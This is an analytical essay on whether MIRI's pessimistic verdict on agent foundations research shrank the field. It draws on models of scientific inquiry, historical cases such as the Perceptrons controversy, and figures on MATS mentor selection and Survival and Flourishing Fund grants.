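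Nobody knows W for agent foundations, even roughly. One way to express that ignorance is to treat every doubling between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years as equally likely. Halving the staff then has about a 10% chance of making the verdict self-fulfilling, wherever the deadline falls, so long as both ends of the range lie within those limits. That chance is modest, and lower still for someone who thinks W is probably in the thousands, but it is large enough to matter to anyone who thinks a solution would greatly reduce the risk of human extinction.

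A verdict can also reduce N by discouraging people from joining. If 20 researchers stay for 12 years and nobody joins them, they do 240 researcher-years of work. If the field instead adds two lasting researchers a year from the second year, and each works at full strength from the start, the total is 372. A verdict that only discouraged newcomers would therefore lose the field 132 researcher-years, slightly more than halving the original staff would. In practice, newcomers need training, which takes existing researchers' time, so the true difference would be smaller. The loss would still be easy to miss, because no one would have lost a job.

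Conceptual work may not divide among people, which is a serious objection to this argument. If each idea has to wait for the one before it, ten researchers may finish as soon as 20 would, and the cut changes nothing. In a milder version of the objection, output grows with the square root of the staff, so four times as many people do twice the work. Halving the staff then reduces output by 29%, and the 10% chance falls to about 5%.

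The objection is strongest if all the researchers are following the same approach. It is weaker if nobody knows the right approach and each researcher is trying a different one, because losing half of them then means losing half the attempts. Descriptions of agent foundations as pre-paradigmatic suggest that the field is closer to the second case. The harm then depends heavily on who leaves, since losing one person with an unusual idea could hurt the field much more than losing ten with similar ideas.

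### Models of collective inquiry

Economists and philosophers have studied the same trap more generally. The usual model is the two-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which someone repeatedly chooses between two options and learns about each only by trying it. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild applied it to a shopkeeper who doesn't know how many customers each price would attract. Even a shopkeeper who balances learning against profit in the best possible way may settle permanently on the worse price after some bad luck.

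Unlike a single shopkeeper, a community can escape this problem because its members can try different things. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community often does best when some members work on a theory that most of them think is less likely to be right, because adding more researchers to the favourite brings diminishing returns. Suppose 30 researchers face two rival approaches, of which at most one is sound. The favourite is sound with probability 0.80 and the other with probability 0.18, which is about where the funder above gave up. Each researcher has a 10% chance of solving the problem if their approach is the sound one. If all 30 work on the favourite, the community has a 77% chance of success. The best division is 22 on the favourite and eight on the other, which raises the chance to 82%.

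If 30 researchers consider only which approach is more likely to be right, they all choose the favourite. Kitcher thought ambition could partly correct this, because a scientist who wants credit has a reason to work where there are fewer competitors. A newcomer who needs a grant or a mentor may not have that choice.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied what happens when the members of such a community share their results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with a group of doctors. They have an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug currently seems better to a batch of patients, then updates on the results and on those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If every doctor comes to prefer the old drug, nobody prescribes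 the new one, and the group never learns that it was better, even if it was.

Zollman found that groups whose members all see each other's results agree sooner but are more often wrong. Bad results from an unlucky run of patients reach all the doctors at once and can turn them all against the new drug. When each doctor hears from only two neighbours, a few are likely to miss the bad news and keep using the new drug long enough to correct the others. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whom Rosenstock and colleagues quote, took this to suggest that scientists might do better to know less about one another's beliefs if "a few authoritative pronouncements would stifle much-needed diversity".

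Rosenstock and colleagues then reran the model with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. Zollman had used ten or fewer doctors and a new drug that worked 50.1% of the time. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000 patients, the advantage of poor communication fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from poor communication. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drug, the fully connected group found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the sparse group found it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Zollman's effect is noticeable only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are hard to tell apart.

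Agent foundations fits at least part of that description, since the field is tiny and clear results are rare. People disagree about whether its prospects are close to those of rival approaches. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that these models simplify so much that nobody can say with confidence which real communities they describe, so the resemblance is only a reason to look for the effect. The doctors also share data, whereas MIRI mostly shared a conclusion, which is harder to correct without the data behind it.

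Keeping researchers ignorant of one another's work would be a strange remedy anyway, and Rosenstock and colleagues prefer others. A community can include stubborn people who keep testing an option that looks worse, or it can insist on more evidence before dropping an option. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, each of eight researchers sometimes tries the option that seems worse. When they do this often enough, full communication becomes an advantage. In all these models, a community needs some variety of opinion for a while to find the better option. The natural equivalent for a research funder is to keep paying a few people in an unpopular field.

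### Fields that lose a leading scientist

The models assume that once everyone has left a line of research, nobody comes back to it. There is good evidence on what happens when a field loses one important person. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked, then compared those subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

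After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. These outsiders' contribution kept growing, and within five years it made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of the outsiders were new to the subfield, and they drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere. The number of their papers in the most cited 1% of the biomedical literature rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise.

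This is the best evidence against the premise that a field that loses people also loses the chance to have its ideas tested. A field's leaders can leave and others can come in with better ideas. The stars had not been deliberately blocking outsiders, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, which they call "Goliath's shadow". Growth was about 13% in the subfields of the more cited stars and about 4% in those of the less cited stars. Someone who thinks MIRI dominated agent foundations could expect its withdrawal to have a similar benefit.

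There are reasons to doubt that the same would happen in agent foundations. A researcher's death is not evidence that the subject is hopeless, and the NIH kept funding these subfields. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so many qualified people worked in nearby fields, and many of them already had salaries. The outsiders did not publish more in total, which implies that they moved from other subjects. Agent foundations has no comparable group to draw on, although mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists could in principle enter it.

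The pattern within the life sciences also suggests that newcomers need a field that is open to them. Outsiders' work grew less, as far as the data can show, where researchers formed a tight group or agreed closely on their questions. Where many of the star's collaborators sat on NIH grant panels, it did not measurably grow at all. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their findings to fields organised differently. Their data include little research done by very small teams, and they give pure mathematics as an example of such research, though they suggest that fields where people mostly work alone might renew themselves more easily.

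### Fields tainted by a retraction

Retractions come closer to a negative verdict, because researchers learn from a retraction that something in a field has gone wrong. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 retracted biomedical papers. They compared papers on the same subjects, published before the retraction by different people, with papers that had appeared beside them in the same journals. After a retraction, citations to the related papers fell by 5.7%, and the loss grew over time.

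The effect on new work was much larger. In fields around papers whose findings no longer stood, the number of new articles fell by about 27% compared with similar fields, and the number of NIH grants fell by about 68%. Neither showed signs of recovering. The steeper fall in grants is what one would expect if funders leave a doubtful field sooner than researchers who have already worked in it for years.

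Researchers may have been right to leave, since a retraction can reveal that a subject that looked promising never was. But Azoulay, Furman and colleagues found signs that people were also protecting their reputations. When a retracted paper's findings were clearly invalid, related work lost about 8% of its citations if the cause was fraud and none, on average, if it was an honest mistake. Academic scientists cited the related papers about 5% less, while scientists at companies, who have less reason to care about academic standing, cited them almost as much as before. Fraud might also make people suspect more fraud in related work, so we can't tell from this evidence how much of the decline was unjustified.

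In one of their examples, people avoided sound ideas because they appeared in a discredited paper. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed in *Science* to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The journal retracted the paper within a year, South Korea cut back its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some scientists left the field. In 2007 researchers at Harvard showed that, although the main claim was false, some of the paper's lesser claims contained useful insights into other ways of producing such cells.

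These findings support the claim that a negative signal can lead to a loss of money and people. A verdict like MIRI's would probably have a smaller effect, since MIRI did not withdraw any result or report any misconduct. Related work suffered no loss when a journal retracted a paper for something that left its findings intact, such as printing it twice, which suggests that the reasons for a negative signal also matter. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues complain that retraction notices often obscure the reason, and recommend a standard way of stating it. A detailed account of why MIRI gave up on agent foundations might have helped in a similar way, by showing newcomers which parts of the work its leaders still thought sound.

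### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

Neural network research is the most famous example of a line of work that returned after a damaging verdict. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved limits on what such machines could do. For example, a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot learn to answer yes only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody then had a good general method for training them. Minsky and Papert had no proof that these networks would fail, but they judged that extending the research to them would be "sterile".

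Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, describes an "official history" in which Minsky and Papert showed that progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon them. He argues that people came to read Minsky and Papert's book this way because symbolic AI, the rival approach of building programs from explicit symbols and rules, was gaining money, authority and institutions of its own. Researchers at the time could have interpreted the same proofs differently. People also rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. His doctoral thesis, *Historical sociology of neural network research*, takes up an argument from the sociology of science that once a controversy closes, the losing side finds it increasingly hard to make its views seem plausible.

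On this account, all five premises held for a time. Two respected researchers gave a verdict that went beyond their proofs, others accepted it, support moved to a rival approach, few people were left to develop networks with more layers, and the lack of progress seemed to prove the critics right. Neural networks now underlie almost all advanced AI, so the verdict was badly wrong about the long run.

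It is less clear that the verdict caused the delay. A reader of *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay posted to LessWrong, argues that neural networks could not have worked twenty years earlier because they needed too much silicon. Early computers were affordable because they reused a small amount of circuitry for every task, while special hardware for neural networks would have been extremely expensive. If that is right, better funding in the 1970s might have produced better theory but few useful machines, and "not yet" would have been a fair verdict. Symbolic AI was also already attracting support for other reasons when the book appeared.

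The case is famous because neural networks came back. People rarely write histories of the many ideas that deserved to be abandoned, so this case can show that a self-fulfilling verdict is possible but not how often one occurs. Neural networks came back partly because some people never stopped working on them, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Even so, the revival took nearly two decades. The delay did not make the later successes less valuable, because neural networks had no deadline. Agent foundations needs to produce results before AI arrives, and if that happens as soon as MIRI's researchers expected, the field could not recover from a delay of the same length.

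## Agent foundations in the MATS mentorship programme

If MIRI's verdict put people off teaching agent foundations, there should be signs of it at MATS, the largest training programme in AI safety. MATS expected 120 fellows (formerly called scholars) and 100 mentors in summer 2026. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues compared that cohort's 60 or so places with the roughly 500 technical researchers in AI safety, and worried that choosing too many mentors with one style of research might steer the field unintentionally.

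MATS has had very few agent foundations mentors since 2023, though it never excluded the field. Most of the decline came before MIRI published its verdict.

### Why a place depends on a mentor

Every place in MATS belongs to a stream, and every stream follows the research of one mentor or of a few who work together. MATS therefore has agent foundations places only if it has an agent foundations mentor, however many people apply. It chooses the mentors first, decides how many scholars each can have, and then lets them pick from the applicants. Rocket and colleagues give two reasons for this order. They think mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to a project, and the number of scholars MATS can afford depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors.

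Until early 2024, MATS's executives picked the mentors themselves. They considered how much a research agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, and how much experience the researcher had. They also weighed "exploration value", the chance that an unusual agenda would lead people to rethink the whole problem. Exploration value is probably the best argument for including a field like agent foundations.

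For winter 2024–25, MATS brought in advisers to rate mentor candidates. Filan and Kidd call this a "chain of trust" in *MATS mentor selection*: MATS chooses advisers, advisers choose mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose their projects. MATS staff oversee each step but don't have to be experts in every subject they support. The drawback is that an opinion at the top of the chain affects every later choice. If advisers think little of a line of research, they rate its mentors lower and fewer of them get in. Advisers also recommend how many scholars each mentor should have, so even the mentors who are accepted may get fewer scholars.

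An adviser might give agent foundations a low rating after studying it, or merely in deference to MIRI. MATS keeps individual ratings and comments private, so outsiders can't tell which.

Funders' opinions affected both how many scholars MATS could take and who could stay on. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS decided who could continue for several more months based on the mentor's endorsement, the scholar's research plan, and whether the scholar had raised money elsewhere. That money typically came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, and MATS treated it as an outside evaluation of the research. A scholar in a field that those two funders doubted would have found it harder to continue.

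### Fewer mentors before the verdict

MATS has not published how many scholars most mentors had. The table gives each cohort's size and its known mentors who worked in or near agent foundations.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Known mentors in or near agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, Vivek Hebbar, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong |
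| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | Wentworth, Hebbar |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | Kosoy |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | Sahil K, with Sophie Libkind |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | Michael Cohen, at the edge of the field |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | MATS's summary names no mentors |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | Abram Demski |

Agent foundations did best at the start of MATS. In its summer 2022 programme, the first with open applications, MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor. One mentor was Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies which concepts different minds would tend to arrive at. According to MATS, his scholar Thomas Larsen returned the following winter to work with Soares.

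*SERI MATS Program* lists 17 mentors for that winter. Three of them, Wentworth, Soares and Kosoy, worked directly on agent foundations. Hebbar worked at MIRI on a more experimental version of the subject. Critch had been a MIRI researcher, and Armstrong had co-written an early MIRI paper on the shutdown problem. A generous count is therefore six of the 17, or about a third.

For summer 2023, *SERI MATS* names only Wentworth and Hebbar from that group, and by winter 2023–24 only Kosoy was left. MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes Kosoy's goal as a mathematical theory of rational agents with limited computing power. Applicants had to solve mathematical problems, and the ideal candidate had already proved difficult original theorems. Ali Cataltepe, one of the scholars, wrote a paper with Kosoy about describing complex environments compactly. Existing algorithms take longer to learn environments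 with more states, and even an environment with a short description can have an enormous number of them.

Scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort started their research on 8 January 2024, the same month that MIRI published its new strategy, and MATS had chosen their mentors before then. The number of mentors in or near agent foundations had therefore fallen from six to one before MIRI announced its verdict, so MATS could not have been deferring to it. However, Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment had been public since 2021.

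MIRI may have reduced the supply of mentors more directly, by dropping research that mentors could have taught. Soares and Hebbar both worked there, and neither was a MATS mentor by winter 2023–24. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, wrote in 2024 that he would have been excited to see the experimental agent foundations research of Hebbar and four others continue at MIRI. MIRI had also hired some MATS alumni.

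MATS had its own reasons to favour other work. In summer 2023, about a third of final projects involved evaluations and demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and another fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a neural network computes its answers. A reader of MATS's review of that summer worried that the programme was neglecting speculative research in favour of projects with clear, quick feedback.

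Kidd replied that MATS then focused mainly on aligning AI built with present-day methods. He expected the most benefit from projects in frequent contact with real systems. He saw speculative research partly as a hedge, and noted that some of the summer's projects had been in agent foundations. He also said that funders' preferences partly shaped the list of mentors. MATS largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for more varied funding to support more speculative work.

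Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $428,942 for that cohort. Its doubts about MIRI's research went back to 2016, so any preference it had for empirical research in 2023 may not have come from MIRI's leaders.

Kidd also said in the reply that MATS had turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor, despite a broad call for mentors. Even if both worked on agent foundations, MATS's selection would explain only part of the fall from six mentors to two. The main shortage in 2023 was of people offering to mentor. MATS may still be partly responsible for that shortage, since some researchers may not have offered because they thought the programme wanted something else.

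The summer 2024 programme began on 17 June, three days after MIRI announced that it was closing the team. MATS had tracks for cooperative AI and value alignment but none for agent foundations. Some related teaching continued, though. MATS's *Matthew Farr* describes a scholar who worked with Sahil K, formerly of MIRI, and Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation. The closure came too late to affect who taught or studied that summer, because MATS had planned to send out its offers by mid-May.

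### How the advisers chose in winter 2024–25

The next cohort started in January 2025, six months after the team closed, and Filan and Kidd describe how MATS selected it. The 87 prospective mentors who applied wanted 223 scholars in total, and MATS expected to have room for 80. It listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 of them, and ended up with the 12 who were available.

Most advisers worked in several fields. Six worked on control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI could do) or red-teaming (attacking systems to find their weaknesses). Six worked on interpretability, five on evaluations, five on governance or security, and three on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors). Two worked on cooperative AI, two on value alignment, and one on agent foundations.

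Advisers rated candidates from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more, then picked some who averaged between 5 and 7 to add variety, partly because it suspected that its advisers were still biased as a group. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to the specialists.

That last rule could decide whether an agent foundations candidate got in. Candidates had a median of four reviewers, and all but one had at least three, so at least two of the people rating an agent foundations researcher normally came from outside the field. Suppose the one specialist gives a candidate 9 and three other advisers each give 6. The average is 6.75, just below the cutoff. If MATS counts the specialist's rating twice, the average rises to 7.2 and the candidate gets in. MATS took advisers' confidence into account but did not publish the weights, so it is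 hard to tell how much this protected a small field.

Agent foundations belonged to a track called AI agency. The results by track were as follows.

| Track | Prospective mentors | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars | Scholars per prospective mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 1.3 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 1.2 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 0.8 |
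| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 0.7 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 0.5 |
| All | 87 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 0.9 |

The five tracks account for 86 of the 87 prospective mentors. The agency track had six mentors, about what one would expect, since the overall acceptance rate would have given it between six and seven. Interpretability had a much lower acceptance rate, apparently because MATS wanted to reduce its dominance after more than half of the previous winter's presentations had been about it.

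The last column is less encouraging. Oversight and control had about twice as many scholar places as agency per person who offered to mentor, because a larger share of them were accepted and those accepted had more scholars each. Advisers' recommendations and the number of scholars each mentor wanted both contributed to this, but MATS did not publish the two separately.

Even the ten agency scholars are a poor guide to agent foundations, because the track also included cooperative AI (how AI systems can avoid conflict), value learning (in which a system learns what people want) and shard theory. Shard theory treats an AI's values as many separate influences that form during training and are active in different situations.

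MATS's *AI Agency* describes four streams run by six mentors. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud led the shard theory stream, which mostly developed new ways of controlling neural networks, though they invited "theory-minded" scholars to help give shard theory a firmer mathematical basis. Andreea Bobu and Andi Peng studied how robots and other AI agents can learn people's preferences. Max Kleiman-Weiner worked on cooperation and suggested, among other projects, testing language models against game theory results about agents that can read each other's programs, a subject MIRI had also worked on. But Kleiman-Weiner described all of this research as "computational and empirical".

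Cohen came closest to agent foundations. He looked for what he called solutions-in-theory, meaning complete designs for an AI that could plan better than any human over the long term, stay open to correction, and have no reason to escape human control. The designs could be impractical as long as the only remaining problem was making them run efficiently. This resembles MIRI's approach of working out what a safe agent would look like before working out how to build one.

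So none of the six was an agent foundations researcher in MIRI's sense. The published figures don't show whether any such researchers applied. If three had applied and MATS had rejected them all, the track's acceptance rate would still be 40%. Given these figures, the advisers were probably not hostile to the whole agency track, but they may have rejected this one part of it.

Outsiders also found the system hard to check. One reader objected that statistics about advisers' fields were not very informative without their names. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, as in academic peer review, but later named 10 of the 12 advisers with their consent. They included Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, all known mainly for empirical alignment research.

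For summer 2025, MATS kept those ten advisers and added at least five more. Two of the new advisers, Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, had mentored MATS scholars in cooperative AI, and another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, was a mathematician active in theoretical alignment research. Agent foundations candidates probably had more sympathetic reviewers, but they also had more competition. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 115 prospective mentors and 57 who took part, and by the following winter MATS was accepting only 27% of those who applied.

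### The pivot to empirical mentors

In late 2025 a critic complained that many MATS scholars knew little about why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd thought this was exaggerated, but he attributed what the critic had noticed to a growing shift from theoretical mentors and research agendas to empirical ones. More and more mentors mainly wanted people who were good at carrying out machine learning research, and he approved of this. The critic replied that companies hiring machine learning researchers offer the most money and prestige, so a training programme will drift towards supplying them whether or not that is what the field most needs.

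A MATS mentor in the same discussion pointed out that scholars feel this pressure too. A mentor may want them to spend their time thinking, but their careers benefit most from legible output, meaning work whose quality an outsider can judge quickly. For a recent cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to think for the entire programme. Another reader, who had applied to MATS without technical skills, found it very hard to find mentors who would accommodate this. The reader wanted a stream where they could write and receive criticism until a thesis emerged, and was unsure about applying at all.

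Kidd thought the pivot might start to reverse. MATS sorts researchers into loose types, including Iterators, who are good at running experiments, and Connectors, who turn theoretical ideas into research others can take up. He expected AI to take over some of the Iterators' work, which could lead mentors to value a broad understanding of AI safety more. Connectors might also be in greater demand once AI agents were good enough to test their ideas. According to Kidd, the proportion of strong Connectors at MATS had fallen, but their number had generally grown with the programme.

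His prediction is about theory in general, and if it comes true, it would help some parts of agent foundations more than others. An AI agent can run an experiment on how language models cooperate, or look for a proof of a precisely stated theorem. But the harder job in agent foundations is usually deciding what the theorem should be, and it is less clear that better testing tools will increase the number of mentors who can teach that.

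### The theory track in 2026

By 2026 MATS had a separate Theory track. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied that summer and 126 received offers. Applicants could choose as many tracks as they liked.

| Stage | Theory | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 (87%) | 1,592 (95%) |
| Could apply to particular streams | 229 (38%) | 638 (40%) |
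| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 75 (33%) | 147 (23%) |
| Received an offer | 36 (48%) | 107 (73%) |

Overall, 5.2% of Theory applicants and 6.4% of Empirical applicants received offers, a fairly small difference. MATS says Theory had higher pass rates at most stages, but its figures show this at only one of the four. Mentors put Theory applicants on their ranked lists more often than Empirical ones, yet fewer than half of those on the lists got a place. That suggests a shortage of places more than of suitable people.

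This conclusion is uncertain because people could choose more than one track. Of the 126 people with offers, 36 had chosen Theory and only 19 had not chosen Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 had chosen both. Some of them may have gone to an empirical stream, so the number who went to study theory could be well below 36.

Nearly a third of all applicants chose Theory, which suggests that newcomers were still interested in theoretical work. But applicants could add a track with little effort, and most Theory streams had nothing to do with agent foundations. If only one in 20 of these applicants mainly wanted agent foundations, that would be 34 people, which is probably more than were working in the field at any one time before 2020. Nobody has published the real proportion. The figures also exclude people who never applied because they saw no suitable stream.

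The selection process had also changed. In earlier years each stream reviewed its own applicants, and Kosoy used mathematical problems to do so. In summer 2026 MATS first reviewed applicants centrally, using language models to screen applications and grade them against set criteria. This review eliminated two thirds of the people who chose Theory before they could apply to any mentor, compared with 62% for Empirical. In the Empirical track, mathematics made up 7% of the score that decided who advanced. MATS did not publish a formula for Theory, where mathematics presumably counted for much more, but a general test may still miss the qualities that a mentor in a small field is looking for.

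Demski writes in MATS's *Abram Demski* that a scholar's fit is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone with little mathematical skill would struggle to produce proofs, and someone with little philosophical skill might not see which theorems are worth proving. He requires scholars to be able to write proofs and to know some probability and expected utility theory. He prefers people who also know updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the plan it would have chosen before making its observations.

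Demski's stream continues the research on trust that he did at MIRI. He meets each scholar alone for an hour a week and the whole group for another two hours, sometimes with outside collaborators. He also tries to guess what engineering advice would follow from a finished theory, so that he can suggest experiments on today's AI systems. After MIRI stopped employing him, MATS, the largest training programme in AI safety, gave him scholars to teach, which is the opposite of what we would expect if MIRI's verdict had closed the talent pipeline.

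Other agent foundations researchers have found it harder to teach outside MIRI. Kosoy planned a separate mentorship programme in 2025, but it did not go ahead for lack of money, according to an update to *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship*. Time is also scarce, and 95% of the mentors MATS surveyed in winter 2023–24 said that taking another scholar would leave them less time for their own projects.

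MATS has grown in the meantime. It moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. In November 2026 the Theory track had eight streams. MATS says they address problems that experiments alone may not solve, and it expects many scholars to keep refining their results after the programme. The subjects include AI welfare, the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and ways for an AI system to prove that its answers are correct. One stream is close to agent foundations and seeks a theory of intelligence that covers agents modelling, threatening and merging with one another. Only Demski's stream is called agent foundations, so if he stopped mentoring, newcomers who wanted to learn the subject at MATS would have no obvious stream to apply to.

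## Small fellowships and grants after the team was closed

When MIRI's agent foundations researchers left at the end of June 2024, they lost their salaries, and newcomers no longer had the one employer they might have hoped to join. For the next two years, most of the field's funding came from small grants. In 2026, Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that includes agent foundations among its subjects but does not plan to train beginners.

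### A network instead of an institute

The search for a charity to host the team led to the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received relatively little money, and its organisers expected the researchers to keep applying for funding separately. They still hoped someone would start a more structured organisation, or join AFFINE and turn it into one.

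Separate funding applications do harm beyond the extra paperwork. A researcher on a one-year grant can supervise a student for a few months but can't promise anyone a job, and nobody is responsible for replacing a researcher who leaves.

The first round of grants after the closure, in the second half of 2024, included only one that clearly went to agent foundations research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended grant of $103,000 for Sam Eisenstat, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI. This was about 0.5% of the $19.01 million recommended in the round. AFFINE is not on the list.

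The fund's method ought to suit an unpopular field. Each recommender estimates how much good every extra dollar would do for each applicant, and the donor, Jaan Tallinn, decides how far to rely on each recommender. A project can therefore get money because one recommender is keen on it, even if most of the panel would give it nothing. Eisenstat's whole grant came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, with nothing from the six on the Main Track.

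The panel was probably not deferring to MIRI's leaders, since it gave MIRI nothing either. MIRI's $54,000 also came entirely from the Freedom Track, though MIRI's large reserves may explain why it got so little.

Eisenstat was also close to getting more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates that the same recommenders would have given him $70,000 more if they had had another $5 million to spend, and $130,000 more with another $10 million. That is about 1.4% of the extra money, more than twice his share of the actual budget. The recommenders ranked his work below many other projects but had not ruled it out.

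Tallinn's money was to reach Eisenstat through two charities, one of which was MIRI. MIRI had declined to host the whole team but was evidently willing to handle a grant for at least one researcher.

### More money in 2025

A year later the field did much better. The table shows grants to agent foundations or closely related theory, in thousands of dollars, taken from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The averaged recommender is a simulated panel member whose opinions are the mean of the other members' opinions.

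| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Averaged recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | 251 | 195 | 147 | 593 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 30 | 258 |
| David Lorell, who works with Wentworth | 80 | 110 | 40 | 230 |
| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 63 | 202 |
| AFFINE, technical research | 43 | 97 | 25 | 165 |
| CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's research group | 47 | 71 | 22 | 140 |
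| AFFINE, algorithm design | 0 | 64 | 15 | 79 |
| Total | 634 | 691 | 342 | 1,667 |
| Share of all money recommended | 4.2% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.9% |

This count is fairly generous, since Wentworth and Lorell never depended on MIRI's team. Even so, Eisenstat's own funding rose almost sixfold. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the round's spending on AI at about $29 million, so these seven grants made up just under 6% of it.

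Two of the six Main Track recommenders were Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, one of the two people whose pessimism MIRI had cited as a reason for closing the team. The fund doesn't publish individual recommendations, so Soares may have opposed all of these grants. But recommenders discuss applications, so he and Bourgon could have tried to dissuade their colleagues from supporting the field. The Main Track went from recommending nothing for Eisenstat to recommending $251,000.

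The averaged recommender's column also suggests that the panel had not given up on the field. In that column, nearly a tenth of the money went to these seven grants, about twice the share they received in either track.

The sums were still small. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated that $1.5 million a year would pay for four to six more researchers at MIRI. At that rate, ignoring nine years of inflation, the 2025 grants would support between four and seven people for a year. The two AFFINE grants, which totalled $244,000, would support about one. Nearly all of the money also depended on a single donor. In the same round, MIRI, by then mainly a campaigning organisation, was offered $1.607 million, almost as much as the seven grants combined. It had to raise matching donations to collect most of that.

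### Six weeks' work to reach the starting line

These grants paid for research, and most recipients had no places for newcomers to apply for. Dovetail was one of the few groups that did. Its leader, Alex Altair, had tried mentoring once before, through AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which volunteers work on a project together. In September 2024, less than three months after MIRI's team closed, he advertised a paid fellowship in agent foundations, covered by a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

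*Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a fellowship that drew fourteen applicants. Altair interviewed four, accepted three, and added one person from the earlier project. He turned others down because their interests were too far from his, they knew too little mathematics, or they were too advanced for him to help. Some applicants already belonged to the agent foundations community, while others seemed to be applying for anything connected with AI. He was impressed by the quality of the applicants and wished he had more money to give out.

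The fellows earned $25 an hour and had cost about $24,000 by mid-February 2025, for roughly 1,000 hours of work. They wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two posts setting out ideas they had not yet made mathematically precise. They also read papers and a textbook together. Getting people up to speed took most of the three months, as Altair had expected from AI Safety Camp. He extended the fellowship by another four months.

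The fellows worked part-time, so "three months" makes the process sound slower than it was. The four of them worked a thousand hours in total, which is about 250 hours each, or a little over six full-time weeks. Dovetail's later advertisements also allow about six weeks for learning enough to see how the field's concepts bear on its problems. If those figures are typical, a newcomer can be ready to start research for about $6,000 in wages. A leader's attention is scarcer than money. Altair let each fellow choose a project, ended up with four unrelated ones, and could not keep up with the technical details of them all. He thought afterwards that some of the fellows would have been just as happy working together.

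Altair had no papers to show for the money because, he said, there were no major results to put in them. Comparable programmes do produce papers in three months, but mostly from experiments, where a fellow can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write up the answer even if it is disappointing. Altair also partly blamed himself. He knew of people who had got similar theoretical results in three months, and he had not produced a result of his own in three years of research. This makes Dovetail weak evidence about how fast agent foundations can move. A more experienced supervisor might have got more out of the same four people, but the field was short of such supervisors.

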